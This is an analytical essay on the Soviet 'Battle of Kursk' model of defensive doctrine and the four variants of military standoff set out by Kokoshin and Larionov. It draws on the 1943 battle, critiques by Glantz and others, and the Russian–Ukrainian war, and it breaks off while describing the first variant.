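# The Battle of Kursk model and the four variants of mutual defense, from Soviet armies to national AI programs

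## The standoff in Europe and the turn to defensive doctrine in 1987

The Battle of Kursk model is a Soviet argument from the last years of the Cold War about how two armed blocs could make a war between them harder to start. Andrei Kokoshin, a civilian specialist on American defense policy, and Valentin Larionov, a Soviet general, based it on the battle of July 1943, when the Red Army was strong enough to attack first but waited behind prepared defenses and defeated a German armored offensive. In August 1987 they used the battle to argue that a prepared defense can beat a powerful attack. In June 1988 they described four variants of military standoff, ranging from both sides ready to attack to neither side able to attack. The variants differ in posture, which is how a side sizes, equips, places and trains its forces. Posture determines what those forces can do at short notice.

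Both articles are about general-purpose forces, the Soviet term for non-nuclear forces, mainly armies and the aircraft that support them. In the 1980s, the largest concentration of these forces was in Germany.

### Two alliances in Germany

West Germany belonged to NATO, the alliance led by the United States. East Germany belonged to the Warsaw Pact, which by 1987 consisted of the Soviet Union and six East European states. American, British and other allied troops were stationed in West Germany, and a large Soviet army group was stationed in East Germany. The two alliances never fought each other, but both planned for a war that would begin at the border between the two Germanies, and each based its assumptions on what the other's forces appeared able to do.

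Kipp (1990), in *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization*, explained the specific grounds for NATO's fears to Soviet and East European defense analysts. The Soviet Union had far more conventional forces in the region than NATO did and kept them well forward. In a war, these tank-heavy forces were to carry the fighting onto enemy territory at once, targeting NATO's nuclear weapons and command posts first. Lecturers at the Soviet General Staff academy in the mid-1970s taught that a general offensive should open with surprise air strikes on enemy airfields. Soviet troops had also used surprise in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and in Afghanistan in December 1979. When the Zapad-81 exercise displayed a new, fast-moving formation of ground and air units, NATO planners began to doubt that they could still hold a line close to the border.

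NATO responded with a plan to use new long-range conventional weapons against Soviet reinforcements far behind the front, before they could reach the battle. Its planners saw this as a way to stop an invasion, but Soviet officers saw it as offensive. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until 1984, described the American concept of AirLand Battle, which also relied on deep strikes, as a scheme for surprise attack by air, sea and land, followed by an offensive to seize territory. His colleagues remembered the surprise German invasion of 1941 and wanted deep-strike weapons of their own. General Salmanov called for fire systems that could answer an attack with a massed strike before the enemy's second wave entered the battle, and for command of the air from the first hours. Kipp points out that such weapons would let a defender strike first, throughout the depth of an opponent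 it only supposed was going to attack.

That sequence is a security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to the other, the other side arms in reply, and both end up less safe. It can arise even when neither side plans to attack, because a tank division or a long-range missile can serve a defender or an attacker, and planners who cannot see intentions will prepare for the worst that the visible forces allow. Soviet secrecy and Western fear both made this worse. Kipp, writing from a US Army research office, concedes that the West's sense of vulnerability had often distorted and exaggerated its view of the threat.

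NATO doubted that it could stop a conventional invasion, so it relied on the possibility of nuclear escalation to deter one. This deterrent depended on uncertainty about when NATO would use nuclear weapons, and the same uncertainty would have made a war very hard to control once it began. A more stable balance between the armies would have weakened the case for relying on the nuclear threat. Kokoshin and Larionov similarly called stability among conventional forces an essential condition for deep nuclear cuts, in the translation published in *World Economy & International Relations* (1987) by JPRS, the US government's translation service.

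### Three scales of military action

Soviet writers divided military action into three scales, and the four variants depend on this division. The tactical scale is the single engagement, such as a battalion holding a village or a battery of antitank guns stopping a column. The operational scale is the campaign, in which whole armies move for weeks toward one objective. In 1929 the Soviet theorist Vladimir Triandafillov, whom Kipp quotes, wrote that successive operations might take territory 200 to 250 kilometers deep in three to four weeks. The strategic scale is the conduct of the whole war. Western armies were slower to treat the operational scale as a separate subject, and the term "operational art" did not appear in American military literature until 1982.

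A force can be defensive at one of these scales and offensive at another. Every competent defender counterattacks locally, for instance to retake a lost hill, and an army unable to do that could hardly hold its ground. The ability to counterattack locally poses little threat to the other side, but several tank armies that can advance 200 kilometers pose a considerable one, whatever reason their owner gives for keeping them. So a government that calls its forces "defensive" tells its neighbors little until it specifies the scale.

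### The two halves of Soviet doctrine

The word "doctrine" also caused confusion. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff used it to mean the principles that guide forces in action, while the Soviets used it more broadly, for an official system of views on war with two halves that went back to the 1920s.

The political half was the Communist Party's domain. It defined the threat, the likelihood of war and the kind of war to expect, as well as the terms on which a war should end and the burden society should carry in preparing for one. The military-technical half covered how to build, arm and train the forces, and how to fight with them at each of the three scales.

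Soviet leaders could revise the political half of their doctrine at a single meeting, but the military-technical half was embodied in tank divisions, officer training and war plans, which take years to change and which outsiders could observe only in part. Western governments had already seen the political half change while the military-technical half did not. From the 1950s on, Kipp recounts, Soviet leaders declared that war was not inevitable, that nobody would win a nuclear war, and that they would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. During those decades the Soviet army in Eastern Europe was still built to attack. A skeptic in 1987 could therefore accept the new declarations as sincere and still doubt that the army would change, because earlier declarations had not changed it.

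### The declaration of May 29, 1987

The Warsaw Pact's leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Berlin on May 28 and 29, 1987, and signed a joint statement of military doctrine. Ott (1987) sent the text to the United Nations on behalf of East Germany in *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative*. The signatories called their doctrine "strictly defensive in nature." They promised never to begin military action unless attacked and never to use nuclear weapons first, and said they had no territorial claims on any state. They also said they would keep their forces within "the limits sufficient for defense."

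Most of this belonged to the political half of the doctrine, but one objective also concerned the military half. The signatories wanted forces in Europe reduced to a level at which each side could still defend itself but neither would have "the means to stage a surprise attack" or to conduct "offensive operations in general." This objective concerns means, which outside observers can count, unlike intentions. Because it covers both alliances, it set a goal for negotiation rather than describing the forces the Pact then had. The signatories acknowledged imbalances in certain categories of arms and proposed that whichever side was ahead should cut. They accepted on-site inspection in principle. They also invited NATO to expert talks in Warsaw or Brussels to compare the two alliances' doctrines, and offered to begin before the end of the year.

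But according to the same document, the Pact's forces would "inflict a crushing blow on the aggressor" if attacked. That could mean stopping an invasion at the border with heavy losses to the invader, or pursuing the invader home, which takes much the same forces as an invasion. The document has no figures for troops, tanks or aircraft that would settle which was meant.

Kipp compares two Soviet readings of the declaration that were in circulation within months. Kokoshin held that the armed forces would rely fundamentally on defensive operations to repel aggression. Dmitry Yazov, the newly appointed defense minister, agreed that defense was the basic way to repulse an attack, but added that it was "impossible to destroy an aggressor by defense alone" and that the forces must afterwards be able to "mount a decisive offensive." Both men could cite the declaration, but the difference mattered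 enormously to NATO planners because under Yazov's reading the Soviet Union would keep the strike forces that NATO feared.

The military-technical half was still open to change, however. Soviet officers had been reexamining large-scale defense in print since 1979, partly because accurate long-range weapons were making massed tank attacks more dangerous for the attacker. Their interest was professional and owed nothing to Gorbachev, so it is somewhat better evidence of a real shift than the declaration is. But they did not go nearly as far as Kokoshin. Those who favored studying defense generally still held that only an offensive could finish a war.

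Western reactions to the declaration ranged from dismissing it as propaganda to waiting hopefully. Enthusiasm was uneven inside the Pact too. Stoecker (1988), in *Eastern Europe's northern tier and proposed changes in Warsaw Pact military doctrine*, speculated that Polish, Czechoslovak and East German officers might be unenthusiastic about the revision because they worried about the defense of their homelands and their own importance in the alliance. The first worry is understandable, since a war that the Pact fought defensively would have taken place largely on their soil.

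According to Kipp, NATO would have been persuaded if Soviet forces in Germany had become a covering army. Such an army could sustain a long "premeditated defense" (one that a side chooses and prepares in advance although it could have attacked) but could not launch a surprise offensive with tanks, artillery and aircraft together. Cutting both sides' forces to equal numbers would not have been enough, because the Soviet army would have had to change how it fought at all three scales.

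### Reasonable sufficiency and non-offensive defense

Two terms from this debate recur throughout the literature on the variants, and they are easy to confuse.

Reasonable sufficiency was the Soviet principle of the late 1980s that forces should be no larger than defense requires. Kokoshin and Larionov define it, in the JPRS translation, as the level needed "for tackling only defensive tasks." The limit depends on what counts as a defensive task. If defense includes advancing into the attacker's country after stopping him, as Yazov thought it must, the principle can still allow a very large army.

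Non-offensive defense means designing forces to hold territory well but attack badly. Such forces might have plenty of mines, obstacles and antitank weapons, but few of the armored formations, bridging units and long-range strike aircraft that an invasion would need. Because the standard depends on an army's composition, a large army might meet it while a small one made up entirely of tanks would not. Kokoshin and Larionov treated non-offensive defense as the most defensive of their four variants.

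### The authors and their two articles

Kokoshin was born in 1945 and trained as a radio-electronics engineer at the Bauman technical institute in Moscow. He then spent about two decades at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of the USA and Canada. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) profile *Andrei Kokoshin* lists his posts there as scientific secretary, head of section and then deputy director. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kokoshin, Andrei Afanasievich*, he made his reputation as an expert on American defense and security policy. In the 1980s he also worked with the physicist Evgeny Velikhov on cheaper Soviet responses to President Reagan's missile defense program, and he oversaw a laboratory at the institute that built computer models of strategic stability.

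Larionov came from the armed forces. As a colonel he had co-written *Military Strategy*, the 1962 book edited by Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky that gave the fullest Soviet account of strategy in more than thirty years. He is listed as an author of both the first edition, which the RAND Corporation published in English (Sokolovskii, Belaev and colleagues, 1963), and the third (Sokolovsky, Denisenko and colleagues). By the late 1980s he was a major general. The partnership probably helped the argument at home, because a civilian who told the General Staff to rethink the offensive was easier to dismiss than a man who had helped write its best-known book.

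Their two joint articles appeared in the same journal, *Mirovaya ekonomika i mezhdunarodnyye otnosheniya* ("World Economy and International Relations"), and later writers often confuse them. "The Battle of Kursk in the Light of Contemporary Defense Doctrine," from the August 1987 issue, makes the historical argument. The editors signed that issue to press on July 17, seven weeks after the Berlin meeting, and the article quotes the new declaration at length. The four variants appear in "Confrontation of General Purpose Forces in the Context of Ensuring Strategic Stability," which the journal's own index, IMEMO's *Authors by year*, places in issue 6 of 1988, the June number. Between the two, in January 1988, Kokoshin published a separate article on offense and defense under his name alone, and an English version of it came out that February in JPRS (1988).

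## What the Battle of Kursk was said to prove

In the spring of 1943 the front line in southern Russia bent westward around the city of Kursk, leaving several Soviet armies in a bulge with German troops on three sides. The Red Army had won at Stalingrad that winter and then advanced too far. A counterstroke by Field Marshal Erich von Manstein drove it back and retook Kharkov, according to Glantz's *The Nature and Contemporary Implications of Soviet Military Strategy* (1990). Hitler chose the bulge as the target of his summer offensive, Operation Citadel. Two armored forces, one attacking from the north and one from the south, would meet near Kursk and trap the armies inside. The plan allowed two days for the link-up and four for the whole operation.

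The Soviet high command knew the attack was coming and had enough troops to attack first. It waited instead, and Kokoshin and Larionov based their August 1987 article on that choice.

### The decision of April 12, 1943

In the JPRS (1987) translation, Kokoshin and Larionov name Marshal Georgy Zhukov as an author of the plan to defend. Stalin hesitated for a long time, with some reason, because Soviet defenses had failed along the whole front in the summer of 1941 and again in the south in 1942. The high command accepted Zhukov's idea at a meeting on April 12, almost three months before the battle.

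Kokoshin and Larionov call Kursk the first time in the history of war that the stronger side went over to the defensive. They don't show that it was the first, but their argument only requires that the stronger side chose to defend. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist whom they cite, held that defense is the stronger form of fighting, and the usual conclusion was that the weaker side resorts to it. An army that defends when it could attack must have a different reason, and Kokoshin and Larionov's is that a good defense destroys the enemy with fewer losses than an attack would. If that was true at Kursk, a Soviet general in 1987 could accept a defensive posture without admitting weakness.

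They contrast Kursk with 1941. They write that before the German invasion, some Soviet leaders were so taken with the idea of immediately carrying a war onto enemy territory that they practically ruled out fighting on Soviet territory. Readers in 1987 would easily have seen the parallel with Soviet planning for Germany. But Glantz, a US Army colonel who specialized in Soviet operations, disputes the history. He argues that Soviet strategy was clearly defensive in the last year before the invasion, with forces in three successive groups from the border back to the Dnieper River, and that later critics of Stalin exaggerated the neglect of defense. If Glantz is right, the Red Army planned a defense in depth in 1941 and still suffered a catastrophe, so the lesson of 1943 would depend less on the choice to defend than on the means the army had by then.

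### How the defense worked

Kokoshin and Larionov count eight defensive lines. The armies facing the Germans built the first three. Behind them, the two fronts (Soviet groups of armies) that held the bulge built three more. The Central Front held the northern half and the Voronezh Front held the southern half. The Steppe Front, a strategic reserve to the east, dug its own line, and the last one ran along the far bank of the Don River. The system was up to 300 kilometers deep, although troops did not occupy all of it. Glantz puts the fully manned depth at over 100 kilometers.

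The JPRS translation also reports that each division dug up to 170 kilometers of trenches on average, and that there were up to 23 antitank guns per kilometer on the most likely tank routes. It says the troops of the Central Front alone laid up to 400,000 mines and other explosive charges between April and June.

Glantz (1986), in *Soviet Defensive Tactics at Kursk, July 1943*, explains how these parts worked together. German tanks first ran into minefields with about 1,500 antitank and 1,700 antipersonnel mines per kilometer of front. Soviet guns covered the minefields, so crews that stopped or turned came under fire. In one division's sector, mines destroyed or disabled 17 of the 40 tanks in the first assault. Behind the mines were antitank strongpoints, each with four to six guns, six to nine antitank rifles, machine guns, and engineers carrying more mines. A division had nine to twelve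 strongpoints, spread through its whole depth.

An attacker who got past the first belt faced a second ten to fifteen kilometers farther back, and had to regroup his forces and redistribute his artillery before attacking again. Meanwhile the defenders brought up antitank reserves, counterattacked with tanks, and sent mobile detachments to lay fresh minefields across the German route. In 1941 a Soviet division had typically held a single thin line three to five kilometers deep. At Kursk, a corps of three divisions held a zone fifteen to twenty kilometers deep, and the Germans had to break all three divisions to get through.

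In the fighting at Ponyri, a railroad station on the northern side, the Soviet 81st Rifle Division lost 2,518 of its roughly 8,000 men in two days and withdrew through the 307th, which was holding the second belt. The 307th had the support of 380 guns, more than any other defending division on the eastern front received during the war. Mines that engineers had laid overnight, together with flamethrowers, disabled 22 German tanks on the morning of July 7. The station changed hands repeatedly over the next days, and Soviet commanders sent two tank brigades and two airborne divisions to hold the area. This was a position defense in that it protected fixed ground, but the defenders attacked almost as often as they held their positions.

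Kokoshin and Larionov report that the German advance stalled after 12 kilometers in the north and 35 in the south. They also write that the Germans never broke deeper than the first army defensive line, which is hard to reconcile with a 35-kilometer advance, and that the battle confirmed the defense's "invincibility." According to Glantz, one German corps in the south broke through two Soviet divisions in little more than a day, and the 4th Panzer Army passed through the whole forward zone into the Soviet rear, where Soviet reserves stopped it. So the defensive lines held in the north, but in the south they only weakened and delayed the Germans enough for fresh tank armies to intervene.

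### What Kokoshin and Larionov concluded for 1987

The authors' central conclusion is that Kursk dispels doubts about whether a thoroughly prepared position defense can withstand a powerful offensive. They add that the defender needs enough antitank weapons of different kinds, sound organization, and a timely and deliberate decision to give up attacking.

They then argue that newer technology could produce the same result. At the end of the First World War, heavy machine guns had frozen the fronts. In the middle of the Second, antitank guns and mines limited what tanks could do. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, guided missiles caused more than half of aircraft losses and up to 70 percent of tank losses. By 1987, aircraft and missiles could remotely scatter mines in front of an advancing army. If the two alliances also made the cuts the Warsaw Pact was proposing, the authors expected that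 each side's defense could become clearly stronger than its ability to attack. This is an early form of mutual defensive superiority, in which each side's defense is stronger than the other side's attack.

The 1973 figures are weaker support than they look, because they give the causes of losses, and a weapon can cause most of an army's losses without stopping its advance. Antitank missiles also helped the attackers that October. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal, seized ground, and used the missiles to protect itself while it dug in, so a "defensive" weapon made an offensive possible.

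The authors warned that there could be "no direct analogies," in the JPRS translation, between Kursk and a non-offensive defense on both sides of the line in Europe. The Red Army had built its defenses in the middle of a war and for entirely different motives, while the arrangement they wanted for Europe would rest on mutual understanding in peacetime and be verified by inspections. By this reasoning, Kursk is evidence that defense can work against massed armor, which is one premise of the proposal, but it cannot show that two rivals would agree to give up the offensive or that either would keep such an agreement.

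### The force ratios and Prokhorovka

Two parts of the article's history need correcting, and both make the German attack look stronger than it was.

The first concerns the balance of forces. Kokoshin and Larionov acknowledge that the Germans were weaker overall but write that they concentrated their troops in narrow sectors. The English text gives the Germans an advantage in the north of 12 to 1 in men and 11 to 1 in tanks and assault guns. This cannot be true of the whole northern side of the bulge. They give the northern German force about 1,200 tanks and assault guns, so a ratio of 11 to 1 would leave the defenders with about 110, while Glantz counts some 3,300 on the two Soviet fronts in the bulge. The figures may refer to a very small sector. A decimal comma may also have been lost, since 1.2 is written "1,2" in Russian, but the text calls the German advantage "pronounced," which fits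 poorly with a ratio of 1.2 to 1.

The Germans did still have local superiority. Glantz writes that two panzer divisions with almost 300 tanks attacked the 78th Guards Rifle Division, which had 7,854 men. The division and its neighbors held up the German corps there for two days. Such cases support the paper's argument better than its ratio does, because an attacker can always choose where to concentrate its forces, and the defender there has to survive until help arrives.

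The second correction concerns Prokhorovka, a small town on the southern side, where the Soviet 5th Guards Tank Army fought the German II SS Panzer Corps on July 12. Kokoshin and Larionov call it the largest armored meeting engagement in history, with up to 1,200 tanks and self-propelled guns in total, and write that the Soviet force finally halted a German grouping of roughly equal strength. That was the standard Soviet account, and Glantz still wrote in his 1986 study that the battle broke the German assault.

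More recent counts indicate that about 290 German tanks and assault guns faced about 610 Soviet ones. For decades, Soviet and Western historians believed that the Germans lost 300 to 400 vehicles there. In *Citadel, Prokhorovka and Kharkov*, Wheatley (2021) compared German inventories from before and after the battle, including one for July 20 that historians had thought lost. He found that the corps lost at most 16 armored vehicles between July 11 and July 20, about 3 percent of what it had. During all of Operation Citadel, it lost 41 of 547. It had 339 vehicles fit for action on the day before the battle and 350 a week later, so workshops were returning damaged tanks faster than the Red Army was destroying them.

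Soviet losses that day were far heavier, with around 340 tanks and self-propelled guns destroyed or damaged, but the Germans did not take Prokhorovka. In *Slain Tiger*, Wheatley (2024) still calls the battle a convincing Soviet victory and credits it to Soviet artillery, antitank defenses, armored reserves and tenacity.

The corrected story may support Kokoshin and Larionov's case for defense better than the legend did. In the battle's most famous tank attack, at Prokhorovka, the Soviet tank army charged with about twice as many vehicles as the Germans had and failed, with enormous losses. Wheatley also points to better German guns, optics, radios and tactics, but the failure is still evidence against attacking with tanks.

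### What the two sides lost

In the wider sense, the battle lasted from July 5 to August 23 and included two Soviet counteroffensives, one north of the bulge toward Orel and one south of it toward Belgorod and Kharkov. A counteroffensive is a large attack that a defender launches after withstanding the enemy's attack. The casualty figures below include the dead, wounded and missing. They come from Wheatley, who takes them from the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, and the ratios are calculated from them.

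| Phase | Soviet casualties | German casualties | Soviet casualties per German casualty | Soviet tanks and assault guns written off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German offensive | 177,847 | 54,182 | 3.3 | 1,614 |
| Soviet counteroffensive at Orel | 429,890 | 86,064 | 5.0 | 2,586 |
| Soviet counteroffensive at Belgorod and Kharkov | 255,566 | just under 30,000 | about 8.5 | 1,864 |
| Whole battle | 863,303 | about 170,000 | about 5 | 6,064 |

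The Soviet totals may be too low. The historian Boris Sokolov, whom Wheatley cites, found contradictions in the official account and estimated 1,677,000 casualties. German tank losses are also uncertain, but estimates for the German offensive range from about 250 to 320 tanks destroyed, a fifth or less of the Soviet figure.

Kokoshin and Larionov described defense as "the most economical method of operations," and the table partly supports this. The Red Army did better, relative to the Germans, when defending than when attacking, and about four fifths of its casualties came in the two counteroffensives. But even behind eight lines of defenses, it suffered more than three casualties for every German one and lost at least five tanks for every German tank lost.

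The later phases also contain evidence against the paper's argument, but the paper omits it. At Orel, the Germans were defending a city they had held since October 1941. They had around 300,000 men and 600 tanks and assault guns. The Red Army attacked with about 800,000 men and 2,400 tanks and took the whole German position in a little over five weeks. Anyone who uses Kursk to show that defense beats attack has to explain why the defenders lost twice in the same battle. The obvious explanation is numbers, which would mean that the defender's advantage is real but a large enough attacker can overcome it by accepting the losses.

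### Glantz's objection

Glantz objects that Kursk was never a defensive operation in the sense that mattered in the 1980s. He wrote in 1990 that it was "inherently offensive in its intent" and only began with a prudent defensive stage. The Soviet high command planned a major offensive for the summer of 1943 and had only to settle its form and timing. Staffs worked out the defensive and offensive phases together and sketched a follow-on advance as far as the Dnieper.

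The timing supports him. The Soviet plan, as Glantz described it in 1986, included two counterstrokes, one against the Germans around Orel while they were still attacking and one in the south once the German advance there had stalled. The first began on July 12, a week after the German attack. The Soviet offensive eventually spread along a 2,000-kilometer line, involved ten fronts with forty field armies and five tank armies, and advanced 600 to 700 kilometers.

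Soviet writers had never hidden that the defense at Kursk was meant to prepare a counteroffensive. Glantz quotes Marshal Ogarkov's article on strategy in the *Soviet Military Encyclopedia*, which gave the purpose of the 1943 defense as "exhausting the enemy and switching to a counteroffensive." Kokoshin and Larionov concede the point in passing when they write that the high command gave up the offensive "at the first stage of the campaign." They also use Clausewitz's claim that defense is the stronger form of war but omit his qualification, which Glantz quotes, that an army should abandon defense as soon as it is strong enough to pursue a positive aim. Clausewitz thought a war naturally begins with defense and ends with attack.

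This does not refute the tactical claim in the 1987 argument. German tanks met the same mines and guns whatever Zhukov intended to do afterwards, and Glantz himself concluded in 1986 that a well-planned defense could deal with the most potent offensive methods of the time. But it does weaken Kursk as a pattern for two wary alliances. The clearest example is the Steppe Front, whose more than 1,600 tanks stood behind the bulge as insurance against a breakthrough and were also available for the counteroffensive. A German observer in June 1943 would have correctly seen trenches and minefields in front and an invasion force behind them.

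Such an observer might also have concluded that it was better to strike first, as Hitler's staff did. According to Kokoshin and Larionov, several German commanders favored standing on the defensive that summer, and Manstein at first proposed letting the Red Army advance and then destroying its southern flank. Hitler would not risk losing the coal and industry of the Donbas, and he and the army staff also wanted to disrupt the Soviet offensive they expected. The Soviet ability to counterattack therefore did not deter the German attack and was one of the reasons for it. Hitler was not a typical opponent and had been the aggressor from the start, but a government with much more peaceful aims could reason the same way.

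Kokoshin and Larionov seem to have accepted much of this within a year, since their 1988 article treated Kursk as the second most offensive of the four variants.

### Numbers, time and intelligence

The Red Army had three advantages at Kursk besides its choice to defend, and any of them might be missing in another war.

The Red Army heavily outnumbered the Germans at Kursk. Current totals for the German offensive, including the Steppe Front, give it about 1.9 million men against 780,000, 25,000 guns and mortars against 10,000, and 5,100 tanks against 2,900. The older totals in Ramos (1995), *Analysis and Significance of the Battle of Kursk in July 1943*, are closer, at 1.33 million men against 900,000. Crow (1985), *An Operational Level Analysis of Soviet Armored Formations in the Deliberate Defense*, observes that German veterans generally explained the outcome by these odds and Soviet writers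 by their doctrine. Numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because, as Glantz points out, the Red Army had outnumbered the Germans before and no earlier German summer offensive had failed in its opening stage. At Kursk the Soviet command concentrated its larger forces in one sector where it expected the attack. Still, the battle offers little guidance about what a prepared defense can do against an equal or larger attacker, which was the case NATO worried about.

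Time was the second advantage. The Red Army had nearly three months to dig, which Kokoshin and Larionov themselves call a luxury it had only once in the war. Much of that time came from Hitler's delays. He put off the attack while he debated alternatives and waited for new tanks, and he approved the final plan only on June 18. Soviet commanders also used the time for training, and Glantz describes how the General Staff turned lessons from earlier defeats into instructions for the troops. A government in peacetime might have years to prepare, but it would have to put minefields and ditches across its own farms and towns. If it left the border unprepared, a surprise attack would meet defenses closer to those of 1941.

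In a footnote, Kokoshin and Larionov credit Soviet intelligence with discovering the German plan, the direction of the attacks, the forces involved and the starting date. They add that Stalin believed the reports, unlike in 1941. Soviet artillery opened fire on the German assembly areas hours before the attack began. Ramos judges this intelligence critical to the Soviet success, but it was incomplete. Crow, who concludes that the Soviets prepared superbly but executed less well, argues that the Red Army misread important parts of the German plan despite its superb sources, and that the mistake nearly had serious consequences in the south. There the Germans attacked with masses of 50 to 100 tanks from the first hour, whereas in the north infantry led the attack. The Voronezh Front was in trouble from the first day, and its later counterattack was much smaller than its commander had intended.

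These advantages also depended on one another. Without good intelligence, the Red Army would have had to spread its mines and guns along hundreds of kilometers of front, and with fewer troops it could not have kept whole armies in reserve to make up for its mistakes. The depth of the defense also protected against bad intelligence, because it gave commanders several days to find the main attack and move troops there.

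### Prepared lines in Ukraine

The Russian defenses in southern Ukraine in 2023 are the closest recent parallel. After retreating in the autumn of 2022, Russian forces spent the winter and spring building belts of minefields, antitank ditches, concrete obstacles and trenches across the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region. Ukraine attacked in early June 2023 with new brigades, some with German Leopard 2 tanks and American Bradley fighting vehicles. Its forces aimed for the towns of Tokmak and Melitopol and, beyond them, the Sea of Azov.

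The first armored columns stalled in the minefields south of Orikhiv, where Russian artillery, antitank missiles and attack helicopters hit them. Ukrainian commanders then switched to small groups of infantry who cleared mines by hand and took one tree line at a time. They captured the village of Robotyne in late August but never reached Tokmak. By November the offensive was over, and General Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's commander in chief, was publicly describing a stalemate. The advance around Robotyne was about as deep as the German advance in the north at Kursk, but it took months instead of a week.

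This is good evidence for the tactical claim of 1987, from a war with satellites, drones and guided weapons. But the special circumstances of Kursk were present again. Russia had more than half a year to prepare, and everyone expected the attack to come in the south. Ukraine had no control of the air, too little mine-clearing equipment, and brigades with only a few months of training. The Ukrainian offensive does not show whether a better-equipped attacker would have broken through.

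Other episodes of the same war show how much depended on preparation. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through thinly held Russian positions in the Kharkiv region and recovered most of it within days. In August 2024 they crossed a lightly defended border into Russia's Kursk region and took hundreds of square kilometers before Russian reinforcements slowed them. Russia took until the spring of 2025 to push them out of nearly all of that territory. In both cases the defending army had modern antitank weapons but too few troops, mines and reserves where the attack came.

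Since late 2023 Russia has done most of the attacking, and its experience shows that the claim has limits. Russian armored columns suffered heavy losses attacking the fortified town of Avdiivka in October 2023, but Russian forces took the town four months later with artillery, heavy guided bombs and repeated infantry assaults. Through 2024 and 2025 they kept advancing in the Donetsk region, slowly and with heavy losses. By then small drones had made it dangerous for either side to gather tanks near the front, so infantry in very small groups made much of the advance. Like antitank missiles in 1973, drones are not purely defensive, because attackers use them to find and destroy the defenders' guns and cut off their supplies.

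Prepared defenses in Ukraine have thus been good at preventing rapid armored breakthroughs but much less good at stopping an attacker who will accept heavy losses for small gains over several years. Preventing breakthroughs mattered more in the Europe of 1987, because NATO most feared a surprise offensive that would overrun much of West Germany before reinforcements could arrive.

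## The four variants of 1988

In June 1988 Kokoshin and Larionov extended their analysis from a single battle to the relationship between two armed blocs. At Kursk one army had attacked and the other had chosen to defend. In peacetime Europe both alliances promised only to defend themselves, but neither believed the other's forces were built only for defense. They sorted such relationships into four variants according to what each side could do if a war began.

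The article's Russian title calls its subject *protivostoyanie*, literally "standing opposite each other," which has been translated as "confrontation" and "counterpositioning." The title also includes "strategic stability," a term that normally referred to nuclear forces and meant that neither side could gain by striking first, even in a crisis. Kokoshin and Larionov applied the idea to tanks, guns and aircraft.

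The article is only nine pages long. The descriptions of the variants come from two Western summaries published in 1990, not from the Russian text. One is by Glantz, and the other is by Bellamy and Lahnstein (1990), in *The New Soviet Defensive Policy*. Christopher Bellamy was a former British artillery officer at the University of Edinburgh, and Joseph Lahnstein was a US Army lieutenant colonel. Both summaries credit the scheme to Soviet analysts in general, so they may include some later Soviet discussion. Their outlines match, but their descriptions of the first variant differ.

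The observable signs in the table are inferences from the forces each variant requires.

| Variant | Response to an attack | Forces kept | Limit of the counterattack | Historical case | What an opponent can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Carry the war onto enemy territory at once | Large armored forces ready to attack | None | Europe before 1914; the Cold War | Attack forces close to the border |
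| Second | Absorb the blow, then launch a decisive counteroffensive | Prepared defenses and large armored forces | None | Kursk, 1943 | Defenses in front, armored reserves behind |
| Third | Defeat the invader and drive him out | Enough mobile forces to defeat an invading army | The border | Khalkhin Gol, 1939; the later Korean War | Mobile forces, but perhaps not the supplies for a long advance |
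| Fourth | Hold ground and counterattack locally | Fortifications, strong points and small mobile units | The local battlefield | None in either summary | No large attack formations |

The order of the variants is easier to understand alongside the theory of attack that the Red Army developed in the 1930s. As Glantz describes it, mechanized and airborne forces would first break through the enemy's tactical defenses and then drive deep into the enemy's rear. Several successful operations of this kind would together achieve the aims of the war. The four variants differ in when this sequence begins and how far it goes. It begins as soon as war does in the first variant and after a defensive phase in the second. An army in the third variant can break through and encircle an invader but stops before defeating the invader's country, and an army in the fourth cannot get beyond local attacks.

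### Kokoshin's article of January 1988

Kokoshin laid the groundwork for this scheme in the article he published alone in January. He argued there that attack and defense had each prevailed in turn over the previous 200 to 220 years.

He argued that new weapons drove these changes, but only once armies had them in large numbers. He took this point from Marshal Ogarkov and illustrated it with the machine gun. In the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, machine guns were too few and too poor to change how armies fought. They mattered more in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, and by the middle of the First World War heavy machine guns had made defense much stronger. Toward the end of the war, large numbers of light machine guns reached the Western Front and helped the infantry to attack.

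The machine gun therefore favored the defender or the attacker depending on its weight and on how many an army had. This is a good reason to classify whole postures, as the June article did, instead of individual weapons. A list of "offensive" and "defensive" weapons would have had to put heavy and light machine guns on opposite sides, and to change whenever armies found new uses for them.

Kokoshin's second point was that governments often misjudged the balance between offense and defense. Almost every army planned large offensives before the First World War, and Kokoshin quotes the Soviet theorist Alexander Svechin's remark that the military world "fell into an offensive hysteria" (JPRS translation). In the war itself, defense prevailed. Kokoshin thought such misjudgments had political consequences, because a government's war aims depend on what it believes its army can achieve.

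So two alliances can be in the first variant even when the available weapons favor defense. That was somewhat encouraging in 1988, because it meant the alliances might leave the first variant without a new invention. But it also meant a strong defense might not deter an opponent who failed to recognize its strength.

Kokoshin's claim that attack and defense alternate through history is loose. He presents the pattern as an instance of a law of dialectics, the Marxist theory of change through opposites, which explains little about when the next change will come. The First World War also fits less neatly than he suggests, because the strength of a defense depends on space and numbers as well as technology. On the Eastern Front in 1915, armies with much the same weapons as those on the Western Front advanced hundreds of kilometers, partly because they had fewer troops for each kilometer of front.

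If the advantage does keep shifting, no arrangement can rely permanently on the superiority of antitank missiles or mines. Two sides that wanted to stay in a defensive variant would have to keep adjusting their forces as weapons changed. Kokoshin worried about this and wrote that weapons and methods of fighting sometimes developed much faster than arms talks progressed. He blamed Western governments most of all, but he also thought negotiators had given too little attention to how weapons and strategy develop, and he called for a new field of "military-political research" to connect the two. The June article is a good example of such research, since it gave diplomats and generals a common set of postures to discuss.

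### First variant: both sides ready to attack

In Glantz's version of the first variant, both coalitions have strong forces organized for attack and intend to move the fighting quickly onto the other's territory. Either or both may be planning aggression, and neither can be sure whether the other is. Glantz treats this mutual suspicion as inherent in the variant.

His main example is Europe before 1914. In August 1914, the German army invaded Belgium and France, hoping to defeat France in about six weeks. The French attacked in Lorraine, and the Russians invaded East Prussia. All three governments said they were defending themselves, and none of the three offensives achieved its aim.

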